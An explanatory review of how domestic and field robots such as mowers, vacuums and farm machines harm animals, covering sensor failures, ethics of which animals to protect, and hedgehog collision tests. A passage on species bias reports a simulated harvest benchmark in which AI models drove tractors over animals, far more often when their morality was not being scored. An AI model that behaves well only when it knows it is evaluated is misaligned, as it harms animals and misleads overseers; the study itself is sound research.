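# Protecting animals from domestic and field robots: recognition, testing and certification

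## How robots come to harm animals they were not designed to meet

Robot mowers, robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots and driverless farm machines work with little or no supervision in places where animals live. They mostly do jobs unrelated to animals, such as cutting grass, picking up dust, carrying groceries or pulling implements across a field. Making them safe for animals involves engineering, animal behaviour and product law. Somebody has to choose which animals to protect, find out what contact does to them, build a machine that detects them early enough to respond, and then show that it works.

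A robot mower can run over a hedgehog feeding on a lawn even when every part of the mower works. It still cuts the whole lawn to the height its owner set and returns to its charger. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, cite experiments in which many robot mowers failed to detect hedgehogs.

Computer scientists use the term "negative side effect" for harm done in pursuing a goal because the goal does not mention the thing harmed. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses the term a little more broadly, for any undesired effect that accompanies the intended one, and gives examples from household machines. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Another, in Florida, ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning,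 smearing them around the house. Both machines were cleaning the floor, perhaps as well as possible with the information built into them.

A robot's task specification describes what the robot is to do and which objects and people its designers expected it to meet. A bystander animal is one that a robot affects although nobody built the robot to serve or handle it. For example, a cow in front of a robotic mower is a bystander, but a cow in a milking robot is not.

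Some specifications mention animals, though usually in passing. *System-Level Development of a User-Integrated Semi-Autonomous Lawn Mowing System* (2019) classes small animals with children's toys as "unpredicted obstacles" and leaves open whether a camera, a lidar or the user should deal with them. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical obstacles in a field as straw piles, stones, utility poles, pedestrians and other machines. It mentions livestock only later, among the moving things that a particular type of camera can detect. Delivery companies say their robots' sensors detect people, cars and obstacles, and Zhang and Smith (2026), in *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare*, infer from this that pets are grouped with inert obstacles.

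Designers can miss a side effect because they did not think of it, because the machine is used somewhere unlike where they tested it, or because users differ in what they mind. An accident involving a vacuum cleaner and hair, for example, came to light only after the machine had reached Asia. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that a side effect is hardest to foresee when it does not interfere with the robot's task. If a mower jams on a garden hose, it stops and its owner finds out why, but if it injures a hedgehog and keeps mowing, the owner may see no sign that anything happened.

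### Injury, distress and disturbance

Engineers do hear about an animal when it gets in the way of a robot's task. Driverless cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not move. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the developers got the cars moving again by letting them edge forward to startle the birds. Whether this harmed the gulls depends on what counts as harm, and it helps engineers to distinguish three things.

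Injury is damage to the animal's body, including death. Distress is a state of fear or stress, which observers must infer from behaviour. Zhang and Smith watched a dog near a small wheeled robot and recorded freezing, retreat, fast escape, barking and whining, as well as how long the dog took afterwards to accept a treat. Disturbance is a change in what the animal does or where it goes, whether or not it is afraid. A gull that hops aside and then resumes what it was doing is disturbed but probably not distressed. Distress and disturbance can be hard to tell apart. Zhang and Smith counted a fixed stare at the robot as stress-related behaviour, but dogs also stare at things that merely interest them.

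The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Collision avoidance addresses injury, but a robot that never touches a dog can still frighten it on every walk. Nudging gulls off the road reduces their risk of injury but is certain to disturb them.

### The sensors

A robot may need five steps to stop for an animal on the ground. *Sensing* turns light, sound, heat or pressure into a signal. *Detection* registers that something is present, even if the robot cannot tell what it is. *Classification* assigns it to a category such as person, dog or obstacle. *Planning* picks a route or a response, and *movement* carries it out. Some robots need fewer steps (one that stops for anything can skip classification), but where the steps depend on one another, each adds to the chance of failure. If each of the five steps succeeded in 95 out of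 100 encounters, and failures were independent, all five would succeed in about 77.

The simplest sensor is the bumper, a switch that closes when the machine presses against something. *Online Coverage Planning for an Autonomous Weed Mowing Robot with Curvature Constraints* (2021) describes Cowbot, a pasture-mowing robot with pressure-activated bumpers around its perimeter as well as cameras and a lidar. A bumper reacts only after contact, and a small animal may not push back hard enough to trigger it.

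The other common sensors work at a distance, and Zhang and colleagues describe how each fails. An ultrasonic sensor emits a high-pitched sound and times the echo. It is cheap and accurate to within centimetres at close range, but soft materials absorb the sound, and fur may well be one of them. A camera records colour and texture, so it is the best of these sensors for telling a cat from a cushion, but it depends on the light, and a single camera does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark and measures shape well, but it gives little information about what the object is, and rain or fog degrades it.

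Radar does the same job with radio waves. It works in fog and dust and measures speed directly, but it has difficulty separating objects less than a metre apart, so an animal close to a fence post could appear to be part of the post. A thermal camera forms an image from the heat that bodies give off, so it works well for warm animals at night. Its contrast drops sharply when the animal is within about five degrees of the background temperature, and vegetation between the camera and the animal weakens the signal.

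### Where the animal drops out

Robotics papers report failures at every step of the chain, mostly with logs, boxes and crates in place of animals. Applying these results to animals requires an inference, though a small one in most of these cases.

A robot can fail to detect an animal simply because its sensor is mounted too high. In *REASAN*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-legged robot with one lidar, at the front above the head. The robot avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 metres but not one of 0.3 metres, which was below the sensor's field of view. Most cats are shorter than that at the shoulder, and hedgehogs are much shorter still. The paper suggests adding a second lidar nearer the ground. *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) describes the same problem indoors. A lidar on top of a cleaning robot leaves a blind area in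 front of the chassis, so small objects come into view only at distances too great for reliable detection. Cameras pointed at the floor can cover this area if the software treats anything that sticks up from the floor as an obstacle. Being large does not guarantee that an animal will be detected either. *PERAL* (2025) notes that ordinary horizontal lidars often miss targets lying on the floor, and the target in its own experiment was a dummy of an adult human.

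Outdoors, a robot's sensor may detect an animal and its software may then discard the detection. Tall grass reflects laser light, and a robot that treated every clump as a solid obstacle would make little progress, so engineers program robots to discount vegetation. To remove false detections, *Collision-Aware Traversability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles in the Context of Agricultural Robotics* (2024) uses plant detection to estimate which parts of a map a farm robot can drive through. Chopra, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Splatblox*, separate passable grass from rigid obstacles such as trees, and report 40% fewer incidents in which the robot froze. This helps robots cross meadows, but it could endanger a fawn or a leveret lying in the grass unless the filter can tell an animal from the stems around it.

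Grass can also hide the animal completely. In one experiment in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a tracked robot met a log in tall grass. The lidar did not penetrate the grass, so the robot's map showed the top of the grass and no log. A controller that relied on the map lowered the robot's front flippers, which slid under the log and stuck. A controller that ignored the map did better and drove the robot over the log, which the robot had never detected.

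Classification brings a different risk, because some robots deliberately push certain categories of object. *Towards Path-Creative Navigation* (Xi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot programmed to clear its own way when an object blocks the route and leaves no room to pass. The robot pushes doors open, shoves boxes and chairs aside, asks people to move, and goes around fixed obstacles. The scheme has no category for animals. If a dog were asleep in a narrow hallway, the robot would push it if it labelled the dog a box, and ask it to move if it labelled the dog a person. The dog would probably be safest with no label, because the robot's lidar would still register an obstacle to avoid.

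Tran and colleagues found videos in which a Tesla's display showed a deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. The display does not necessarily match what the driving software uses.

A planner can go wrong even with sound information, if it counts the wrong costs. Weeda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Through Clutter With Movability Awareness of Blocking Obstacles*, built one for a wheeled robot that may push things weighing up to 30 kilograms and prefers the lighter ones. When the robot has to squeeze through a gap, each obstacle beside the gap adds a cost of

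$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{r}\right)\cdot m$$

where *d* is the obstacle's distance from the planned path, *r* is the safety margin (0.3 metres in the experiments) and *m* is the obstacle's mass in kilograms. Passing 10 centimetres from a 20-kilogram crate costs 13.3. Passing equally close to a 4-kilogram cat would cost 2.7, so the planner would steer towards the cat. A further term penalises contact force, but the force it counts is the load on the robot's own joints. If an object resists, the robot revises its plan only when the signs of resistance have lasted more than 30 seconds. Weeda and colleagues wrote all this for crates, and for crates it is sensible.

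A robot can lose track of an animal that is underneath it. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, keeps a grid map in which each cell is free or occupied. By default, according to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, it clears any occupied cells beneath the robot's footprint, presumably to stop stray readings from trapping the robot where it stands. If a kitten crawls under a parked robot, the map therefore shows clear floor there when the robot sets off. Larger machines with quite different software have a similar blind spot, and a cat in San Francisco died under a driverless taxi.

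A robot that detects an animal may still harm it. One of the online discussions that Tran and colleagues collected concerns a Waymo car that killed a small dog after detecting it. A company spokesperson said the dog's path had made avoidance difficult.

### What is known about real encounters

The review by Tran and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to gather evidence on encounters between animals and autonomous machines. They searched two academic databases, found 933 different papers and kept 45. They also added 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions of such encounters, leaving out promotional films and staged tests, and interviewed eight experts, including a veterinarian, a conservation scientist and researchers on automated vehicles.

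They sorted what they found into five areas of concern:

- *Physical impact* covers collisions and failures to detect.
- *Behavioural effects* covers stress, avoidance and aggression, such as dogs barking at or backing away from delivery robots.
- *Accessibility concerns* arise when a machine confuses a guide dog or blocks its way, and so strands the person holding the harness.
- *Ethics and regulations* takes in questions such as how to weigh an animal's life against a human's in an unavoidable crash.
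- *Urban disturbance* means disruption to people, for instance when a dog's reaction to a robot holds up a pavement. It is not disturbance of the animal in the sense used above.

Most of the direct harm to animals falls in the first two areas. The five headings came from the papers and were then applied to the videos and discussions, so finding a sixth in the online material was unlikely.

Only 9 of the 45 papers studied animals' encounters with the machines directly. The other 36 discussed animals in debates on ethics, policy or design, or just mentioned them. Even among the nine, four relied largely on what people reported, including a survey of 212 dog owners and interviews with guide dog handlers. Three dealt with drones. One compared how 20 dogs, some anxious and some healthy, moved around a robot. The remaining study, on mowers, was the only one to examine bodily damage from a machine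 on the ground, and it used dead hedgehogs.

Household and farm machines are almost absent from the review. Two of the 45 papers concern robot mowers, and none of the videos or discussions do. This is due at least as much to the search terms as to how often these machines meet animals. The terms included drones, delivery robots and self-driving vehicles, but not mowers, vacuum cleaners or farm machines. The review also excluded purely technical papers, such as those on detection algorithms, so it is a poor guide to how well sensors detect animals. The online searches were in English, and the species found live mostly in the northern hemisphere.

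The material shows that several kinds of harm happen. It seldom shows which step failed, because a video of a car hitting a deer looks much the same whether the sensor missed the deer or the planner responded too late.

The review's main limitation is that it can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. A rate needs a count of injuries and a count of encounters, or at least of operating hours, and the review has neither. Among the videos of driverless cars, successful detections outnumbered failures, but people upload what strikes them as remarkable, which could be a near miss as easily as a collision. The review also misses injuries that nobody sees, such as when a mower hits a hedgehog at night in an empty garden, because nobody is there to film them or post about them on Reddit.

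## Deciding which animals to protect, and from what

A designer who wants a robot to spare animals must first decide which ones, because no household machine can spare them all. Oliver Bendel (2017) points out in *LADYBIRD* that an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up spiders and beetles along with fluff and breadcrumbs. Bendel, a machine ethicist at a Swiss university, designed a vacuum cleaner that would stop for some animals.

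People tend to justify protecting an animal on one of four grounds: evidence that it can suffer, its legal status, the rarity of its species, or the robot owner's attachment to it. The table roughly compares four animals on each.

| Ground | Cat | Wild hedgehog | Ladybird | Cockroach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of suffering | Strong | Strong | Some, from few studies | Some, from more studies |
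| Legal status | Protected, and somebody's property | Protected in much of Europe | Usually little protection | Usually little protection |
| Rarity | Very common | Declining in parts of Europe | Depends on the species | Household species are common |
| Owner's attachment | Usually strong | Varies | Often liked | Usually disliked |

A designer who considered only rarity would protect the hedgehog and give the cat no more protection than the cockroach. If the designer went only by the owner's feelings, the robot would protect the cat and probably the ladybird, but might not protect the hedgehog, which the owner may never have seen. Owners like ladybirds and loathe cockroaches, but the evidence that cockroaches can suffer is, if anything, better than the evidence for ladybirds.

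Legal status is the easiest basis for choosing which animals to protect, but the hardest to defend on its own, because it often depends on what people use the animal for. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, but left out birds in research and farming. Legal status also changes, as when Britain brought crabs and lobsters into its animal sentience law in 2022. That law still excludes insects. The EU's machinery rules use their own category, "domestic animals", which includes farm animals.

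The experts whom Tran and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much an animal's rarity should matter. One wondered whose life matters more when there are billions of humans and only a few hundred of some other species. Another replied, in effect, that only individuals can feel, not species. Protecting one species can also mean killing animals of another, and the experts mentioned that Australia culls wild horses to protect native frogs. A robot that looks for red wing cases with spots might not distinguish a scarce native ladybird from a harlequin, an Asian species that has spread across Europe.

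Attachment is the least principled of the four grounds. One of the experts admitted to valuing a dog above a spider because dogs are cuddly and spiders are creepy. But attachment helps sell robots, and it sometimes protects animals that the other grounds miss. Bendel mentions snakes and lizards that have escaped from a terrarium, and their owner would want the vacuum cleaner to stop for them.

The reason for protecting an animal also affects which harms matter. If animals are protected to prevent suffering, distress matters as well as injury, and a slow death is worse than a quick one. An insect that survives the suction and dies later in the dust container may fare worse than one killed at once. If animals are protected because they are rare, killing a hedgehog matters, but frightening one hardly does unless the fright stops it breeding. If an animal is protected because its owner is attached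 to it, the harms that matter are mainly those the owner notices.

### What counts as evidence of suffering

Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, the unconscious process of detecting and avoiding harmful stimuli. A cockroach that runs from a hot surface shows nociception, but this does not establish that it feels anything, and the cockroach cannot report whether it does.

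Researchers therefore look for several signs at once. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, set out a checklist of eight. Four concern the nervous system:

- receptors that respond to harmful stimuli;
- brain regions that combine information from different senses;
- pathways connecting the receptors to those regions;
- reactions to harm that change under painkillers or the body's own chemicals.

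The other four are behaviours:

- weighing harm against reward;
- tending or guarding an injury;
- learning new ways to avoid harm;
- seeking out painkillers when hurt.

Under the framework, welfare law should treat a group of animals as sentient if scientists are highly confident that the group meets at least five of the eight criteria.

Adult cockroaches and flies meet six of the criteria. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* describes an experiment in which Madagascar hissing cockroaches reacted to heat by lifting their legs, trying to escape and hissing. Gabapentin, which dulls pain responses in vertebrates, altered these reactions. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports that bees now meet five criteria. Ladybirds are beetles, and *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*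 lists beetles among the groups that most need further study. Cockroaches may therefore meet more criteria than ladybirds mainly because scientists keep cockroaches in laboratories, rather than because the two insects differ in what they feel.

Meeting five of the eight criteria falls far short of proving that an animal is sentient. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that unconscious people meet several, and that rats without a forebrain still protect their injuries. They defend the threshold by pointing out that when the United States extended its law to birds, the published evidence would have satisfied only three criteria, and few people now think the extension was a mistake. One objection is that birds seemed likely to be sentient regardless of the published evidence. Fischer and colleagues answer that this was much less obvious in 1970, when behaviourism still dominated psychology. That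 weakens the objection, though many people who approve of protecting birds have surely never looked at the evidence.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) goes further and includes all adult insects. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. All adult insects have a brain structure, the central complex, that seems to model the moving body in space much as the vertebrate midbrain does. Birch argues that it would be a double standard to accept such evidence for all fish but not for most insects. His category therefore includes ladybirds, despite the shortage of studies on beetles. It excludes spiders and insect larvae, which he classes as priorities for investigation, so a caterpillar has a weaker claim to protection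 than an adult moth.

Birch argues that people's basic duty to sentience candidates is to avoid causing them gratuitous suffering. Suffering is not gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate precautions. He doubts that this duty would require anyone to give up driving or let ants roam the kitchen. A proportionate precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how people treat similar risks. Birch wants citizens' panels to make these judgements.

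Critics object to the framework on several grounds. Peter Carruthers, whom Birch quotes, once took it as a fixed point that invertebrates have no direct moral claims on people. Birch's own fixed point is the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering, and he would let a citizens' panel test Carruthers's belief that most ordinary people share his view. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) discuss the worry that humans might have to be sacrificed for insects if sentience is central to moral standing and insects turn out to have it, a far greater sacrifice than stopping a vacuum cleaner for a ladybird.

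Farhan Lakhany objects that Birch cannot both guide action and stay neutral about what consciousness is. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that every living thing is conscious, as a reasonable position, but his criteria demand kinds of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Keeping those criteria means taking a side against biopsychism, but without them all life would qualify and the framework could not guide action. This looks like a real problem for the theory, but it needn't trouble designers much, since anyone who builds a lawn mower already assumes that grass doesn't need protection.

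Another criticism is that the checklist is too narrow. Lane and Clayton (2026), in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, argue that signs of pain can establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, but that legal protection should extend to other aspects of its experience. This supports counting fear and frustration, as well as wounds, among the harms robots can cause.

### Bendel's LADYBIRD

Bendel published his first design for LADYBIRD in 2014, and in 2017 his university advertised a student project to build a prototype. The robot would follow a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next step. While it is vacuuming, it checks three things in order:

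1. Is something in the path? If not, the robot keeps cleaning.
2. Is it an animal? If not, the robot goes on to other considerations.
3. How large is it? The suction can't harm a cat, but it can kill a ladybird, so the robot stops for the ladybird and, if necessary, tells the user.

The tree is "annotated", meaning that a programmer can add numbered notes at each branching point to justify the choice. Some reasons are moral, and others concern cost or safe operation. The manufacturer could print the notes in the manual, where a buyer could read them and disagree with the reasons.

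Bendel argues for sparing ladybirds because many people like them, some think they bring luck, they eat aphids, and they are too slow to get out of the way. He says little about whether they can suffer. According to Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026), he backed a Swiss campaign for primates' rights in 2021 and said that mammals, reptiles and amphibians should have basic rights too. His list did not include insects. He seems to want ladybirds protected mainly because they are popular and useful.

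The size question measures danger, not moral importance. Birch warns against using brain size as a guide to sentience, and in Bendel's tree the smaller animal gets the protection. But the question covers only the danger from suction, and a cat that is safe from that can still be frightened. Bendel suggests elsewhere in the paper that image recognition could keep the robot from harassing cats and dogs. He also suggests that the robot might scare small animals out of its way, which would cause them some distress but prevent injury.

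The order of the questions also matters. If the robot mistakes a ladybird for a crumb at the second question, it never reaches the third. To prevent this, Bendel would combine a colour sensor, a check for the pattern of spots, and recognition of the whole animal. He notes that a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. The robot could instead collect small creatures in a separate container for the owner to release. It would not have to stop, but it might injure them on the way in.

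A robot that applied the three questions literally would also spare cockroaches, since they are animals small enough to suck up. Bendel accepts that people must fight some cockroach species, so his robot needs a fourth question, about species, which is harder for its sensors to answer. Some customers might want a version that still sucks up spiders, and he concedes that this would contradict the animal-friendly approach. In *Towards animal-friendly machines*, Bendel (2018) writes that annotated decision trees in general are "not without problems and contradictions", but he values them because they produce well-founded actions that a machine repeats reliably.

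### Whether the owner's morality is enough

Bendel argues that moral machines in homes and gardens don't need a morality everyone shares. Critics of machine ethics often object that a moral machine would need one and that none exists. In his view, the vacuum cleaner does what its owner would do, and people who disagree can use labels and product information to choose different models. He compares this to the market for fair trade and organic goods.

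The problem is that the owner makes the choice but the animal suffers the harm. Someone can save money by buying a cheaper model that kills spiders. Fair trade has the same weakness, since a shopper who buys ordinary coffee passes a cost on to a grower, but growers can at least organise, complain or sell to someone else. The problem is worse outdoors, where the animal may have no connection to the robot's owner. A wild hedgehog crosses many gardens in a night, and the cat on the lawn may be the neighbour's.

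The best reply is that the robot does nothing to an animal that its owner could not already do. People are free to suck up spiders with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, and many do. If manufacturers had to wait for general agreement about whether to spare spiders, they would go on selling machines that spare no animals, so it is an improvement if some customers choose LADYBIRD.

Letting owners decide which animals their robot protects works fairly well for spiders indoors, although a person who is vacuuming can see the spider and change their mind, while a robot may run every day in an empty flat. It works badly for hedgehogs and cats, because owners are not free to injure those animals by hand, and buying a robot should not change that. It seems sensible to let owners add protections but not remove the basic ones. Tran and colleagues interviewed an expert who imagined a button that turns animal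 avoidance on or off, and they treat the idea as a reason for regulatory oversight. If owners could not remove basic protections, a mower would have no such button for hedgehogs, though a vacuum cleaner might have one for spiders.

### People, animals and property

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving drew up twenty rules for cars in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 7 puts human life first when harm is unavoidable, and requires engineers to program vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The rules are official recommendations and do not bind the industry (Bird & Bird, *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, 2017).

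Rule 7 mentions animals and property together, but a later chapter of the report gives some animals priority over property. The commission says that people have a duty to preserve animals from harm because animals are sentient, and that where no person is at risk, protecting "highly developed" animals should always come before preventing simple, calculable damage to property. It specified "simple" damage because some property damage, such as an oil spill from a road tanker, can go on to hurt people.

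This second ranking matters more for mowers and vacuum cleaners. A robot mower will rarely have to choose between harming a person and harming a hedgehog, but it may often have to choose between harming a hedgehog and leaving a strip of lawn uncut, which is not even damage. The commission does not say which animals are highly developed. Cats and hedgehogs presumably are and ladybirds presumably aren't, though Birch would question whether an animal's development is relevant.

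### Bias between species in AI systems

A designer could leave these choices to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The choices would then reflect the model's preferences among species, which researchers have begun to measure.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,003 statements expressing speciesism, which is discrimination based on species, such as a remark about loving a new pigskin jacket. On average the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34% morally wrong. They rated the treatment of rabbits wrong most often (69%) and the treatment of sheep least often (27%). A low score isn't necessarily an error, since plenty of thoughtful people see nothing wrong with a leather jacket. The difference between rabbits and sheep is harder to defend, and it fits Western custom better than any theory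 about which animals suffer. When asked to write longer texts, the models often rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to rationalise harm to other animals.

Such answers may not predict behaviour. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) criticises existing tests on this ground, because they mostly score text and do not show what a model does once it has tools. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. Rocks served as a control. Hitting one used fuel and dented the tractor, and the models almost never did so, so they evidently understood the choice.

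All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no preference, the chance of all nine differing in the same direction would be about four in a thousand. They also drove over boars more often than pigs. Boars and domestic pigs are usually considered the same species, so a difference in their capacity to suffer is very unlikely to explain this. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models partly treated farm animals as assets, but the messages the models sent while driving neither confirm this nor rule it out. In the written tests, farmed animals fared worse than wild ones. The two studies group animals differently, but the opposite results are still a good reason not to infer how a robot will treat animals from its written answers.

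In HarvestBench, the instructions affected how many animals the models drove over far more than the species did. GPT-5.6 Terra hit 0.4% of the animals when its briefing said that the crew's morality would be scored, and all of them when the briefing left this out. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%. HarvestBench is a game, and its prompts name each animal, which a camera cannot do reliably. Still, a manufacturer should not expect "act morally" to have much effect in a robot's instructions if a page of operating details follows it. A fixed rule of the LADYBIRD kind is cruder, but changes to the instructions do not affect it.

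### Protecting a creature nobody has identified

All of this assumes that the robot or its designer can identify the animal, and often neither can. Birch's framework is useful here because it separates two questions that people often confuse: what moral status an animal has, and whether ignoring the animal would be reckless. A designer can answer the second question without answering the first if the precaution is cheap enough.

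Suppose a mower detects something hedgehog-sized that it cannot classify. Let *p* be the probability that the thing is an animal the mower would kill, *H* the badness of killing it and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot H > C$$

In an invented example, each stop delays a mower by 30 seconds. One person thinks killing a hedgehog is as bad as wasting ten hours of mowing time, and another thinks it is only as bad as wasting one hour. The first should want the mower to stop if the chance that a hedgehog is in the way is above 1 in 1,200, and the second if it is above 1 in 120. They disagree tenfold about the value of a hedgehog, but both should want the mower to stop when the chance is 1 in 100. Doubts about whether an animal can suffer also lower the expected harm, but if stopping takes little time, the decision often stays the same.

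In practice, this means reversing Bendel's second question. LADYBIRD protects what it recognises as an animal, whereas a precautionary mower would protect anything it does not recognise as safe to run over. It would therefore protect a hedgehog, a hare or an escaped tortoise without needing any of them on a list. One way to do this is open-set recognition, which lets a classifier report that a thing fits none of its known categories. Birch favours a similar shift in regulation, with producers having to show that a product is safe instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. The rule may also appeal to people who care nothing for animals. Bendel points out that a vacuum cleaner able to tell what it is about to suck up could also save dropped jewellery.

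The rule takes too much time to follow when the unidentified things are small and numerous. If a vacuum cleaner met a thousand unidentified specks in one run, most of them crumbs, and paused five seconds for each, it would lose 83 minutes. The designer then has to go back to a list of recognisable animals, as Bendel did, and accept that the robot will suck up any animal not on it. Birch's test of proportionality allows this, provided that someone has considered which precautions justify their drawbacks. A precautionary rule therefore protects hedgehogs much better than ladybirds, because of the time lost stopping for dust rather than any judgement about the value of a ladybird's life.

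## Measuring what contact does: robot mowers and hedgehogs

A precautionary mower can stop only for a hedgehog that its sensors detect. In experiments published in 2021, none of the robot mowers tested detected a hedgehog before touching it, yet some of them did not damage it. The way these machines move, cut and sense obstacles helps explain both results.

### How a robot mower cuts and steers

An ordinary rotary mower swings a blade about 50 centimetres long. A robot mower typically has a spinning disc with a few razor blades, each less than four centimetres long, according to Singh, Boeri and colleagues in *Autonomous or Robotic Mower Use on Florida Lawns*. The disc usually cuts a strip less than 30 centimetres wide, so the robot may take ten times as long as a petrol mower to mow the same lawn, and it generally runs every day. It also has no one walking behind it who might notice an animal.

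Many robot mowers drive in a straight line until they reach a buried boundary wire or bump into something, then change direction. Most robot mowers in the United States worked this way until 2023, according to *Robotic mowing technology in turfgrass management* (McElroy, Strickland and colleagues, 2025). Satellite positioning then let mowers follow regular rows, and in 2024 companies began to add cameras and lidar, which locate the mower and the objects around it at the same time.

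A mower that wanders at random crosses the same ground repeatedly. If an animal keeps still, the blades pass over its position on average

$$N = \frac{v \cdot w \cdot t}{A}$$

times, where *v* is the mower's speed, *w* the width of the strip it cuts, *t* the time that the mower and the animal share the lawn, and *A* the lawn's area. Take a mower that moves at 0.4 metres per second and cuts a 20-centimetre strip on a lawn of 500 square metres. If a hedgehog sits still there for ten minutes, *N* is about 0.1. If the same thing happens every night for a month, *N* is about 3. I have invented these figures, and real hedgehogs wander about, but *t* is the easiest of the four quantities for an owner to change.

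### What the mower does on contact

The European safety standard for robot mowers describes what should happen when one hits something. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to that standard, requires an obstruction sensor, which can be a simple mechanical bumper. Once something activates the sensor, the mower must stop driving forward within

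$$t = \frac{D}{v}$$

where *D* is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blades can reach. At 0.4 metres per second, a mower with its blades 20 centimetres behind the front edge has half a second. The blades therefore never reach a fixed object that activates the sensor. The mower then moves off in another direction, and if the object is still pressing on the sensor after three seconds, the blades must stop.

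A bumper detects a tree well, but a hedgehog may not push back hard enough to trigger it. The standard allows the mower to press against an obstacle with up to 260 newtons in the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. Assuming a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a one-kilogram hedgehog on grass would resist with only about 5 newtons before it slid, and a 200-gram juvenile with about 1. Even the lower limit is about 26 times what the adult can resist. Many bumpers are surely more sensitive than the standard requires, but one designed for legs and furniture could easily miss a juvenile.

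If the bumper misses the animal, the housing is the next protection. A tester pushes a probe shaped like a human foot towards the blades from every side, with up to 20 newtons of force, to check that it can't reach them. The international version of the standard, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), added a probe shaped like a standing child's foot. However, the housing needs a gap to let grass in, and a young hedgehog may fit through a gap that keeps out a foot.

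The last safeguards are sensors that respond when something lifts or tilts the mower. The blades must stop within two seconds, which is a long time for an animal already underneath. The lift sensor was disputed even as a protection for people. The British committee voted against the original European standard, and BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) records the committee's concern that the 60-degree angle at which the sensor operates is excessive.

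### A small animal that keeps still in the dark

Hedgehogs feed mainly at night, when a camera needs a lamp to detect them. An alarmed hedgehog often freezes or curls up, which is a good defence against many predators but makes it harder for a mower to detect. Software that looks for movement misses a still animal, and a low, rounded body can look much like a clump of grass in lidar data.

Mowers with newer sensors can still fail to avoid low objects. Davis (2026), in *Dreame A3 AWD Pro Review*, tested a $3,200 lidar mower that mowed over some daylilies and got badly snagged on a low wire fence. Davis fixed this by redrawing the boundaries on the mower's map, after which it worked well even at night. Redrawing the map wouldn't protect a hedgehog, because hedgehogs move around. Davis also liked the way the mower ran over slightly taller plants that a rival avoided, though he saw a downside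 to this too. A manufacturer that made its mower more cautious around anything low and soft might therefore get complaints about untidy edges.

### The collision experiments

Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran the main experiments on what contact does. They tested 18 robot mowers in collisions with dead hedgehogs, and Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* quotes their summary of the results:

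- Some models caused extensive damage, while others consistently caused none.
- No model detected a hedgehog without touching it.
- No model detected the dependent juveniles, which are young hedgehogs that still rely on their mother.

The first result is the most useful to a manufacturer because it shows that engineers had already built mowers that could hit a dead hedgehog without damaging it, even without a camera that recognises animals. No mower detected a hedgehog at a distance, so the harmless models must have owed their results to what happened during or after contact. Their bumpers may have responded to a light push, their housings may have nudged the body aside, or their blades may have been too far in to reach it.

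The result for juveniles is more worrying because it suggests that the bumpers, which can respond to an adult, did not respond to a small body at all. In that case, a young hedgehog's safety depends only on the housing and the blades. Tran and colleagues likewise report that the damage was worst for small and juvenile animals. Their account of the experiments is otherwise a little misleading, because it says that "many" mowers fail to detect hedgehogs, when none of the 18 detected them without contact, and it leaves out the models that did no damage.

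Using dead hedgehogs spared live ones and let the researchers see what a blade does to real skin and spines, which a foam model would show less well. But a dead hedgehog does not curl up, tense its muscles or run away after the first bump. A live one might escape a slow mower, or curl up into a taller, firmer obstacle that the bumper is more likely to detect. It could also fare worse, for instance by tucking itself under the housing. Tests on dead animals also can't show whether a mower that causes no visible injury would still terrify a live hedgehog.

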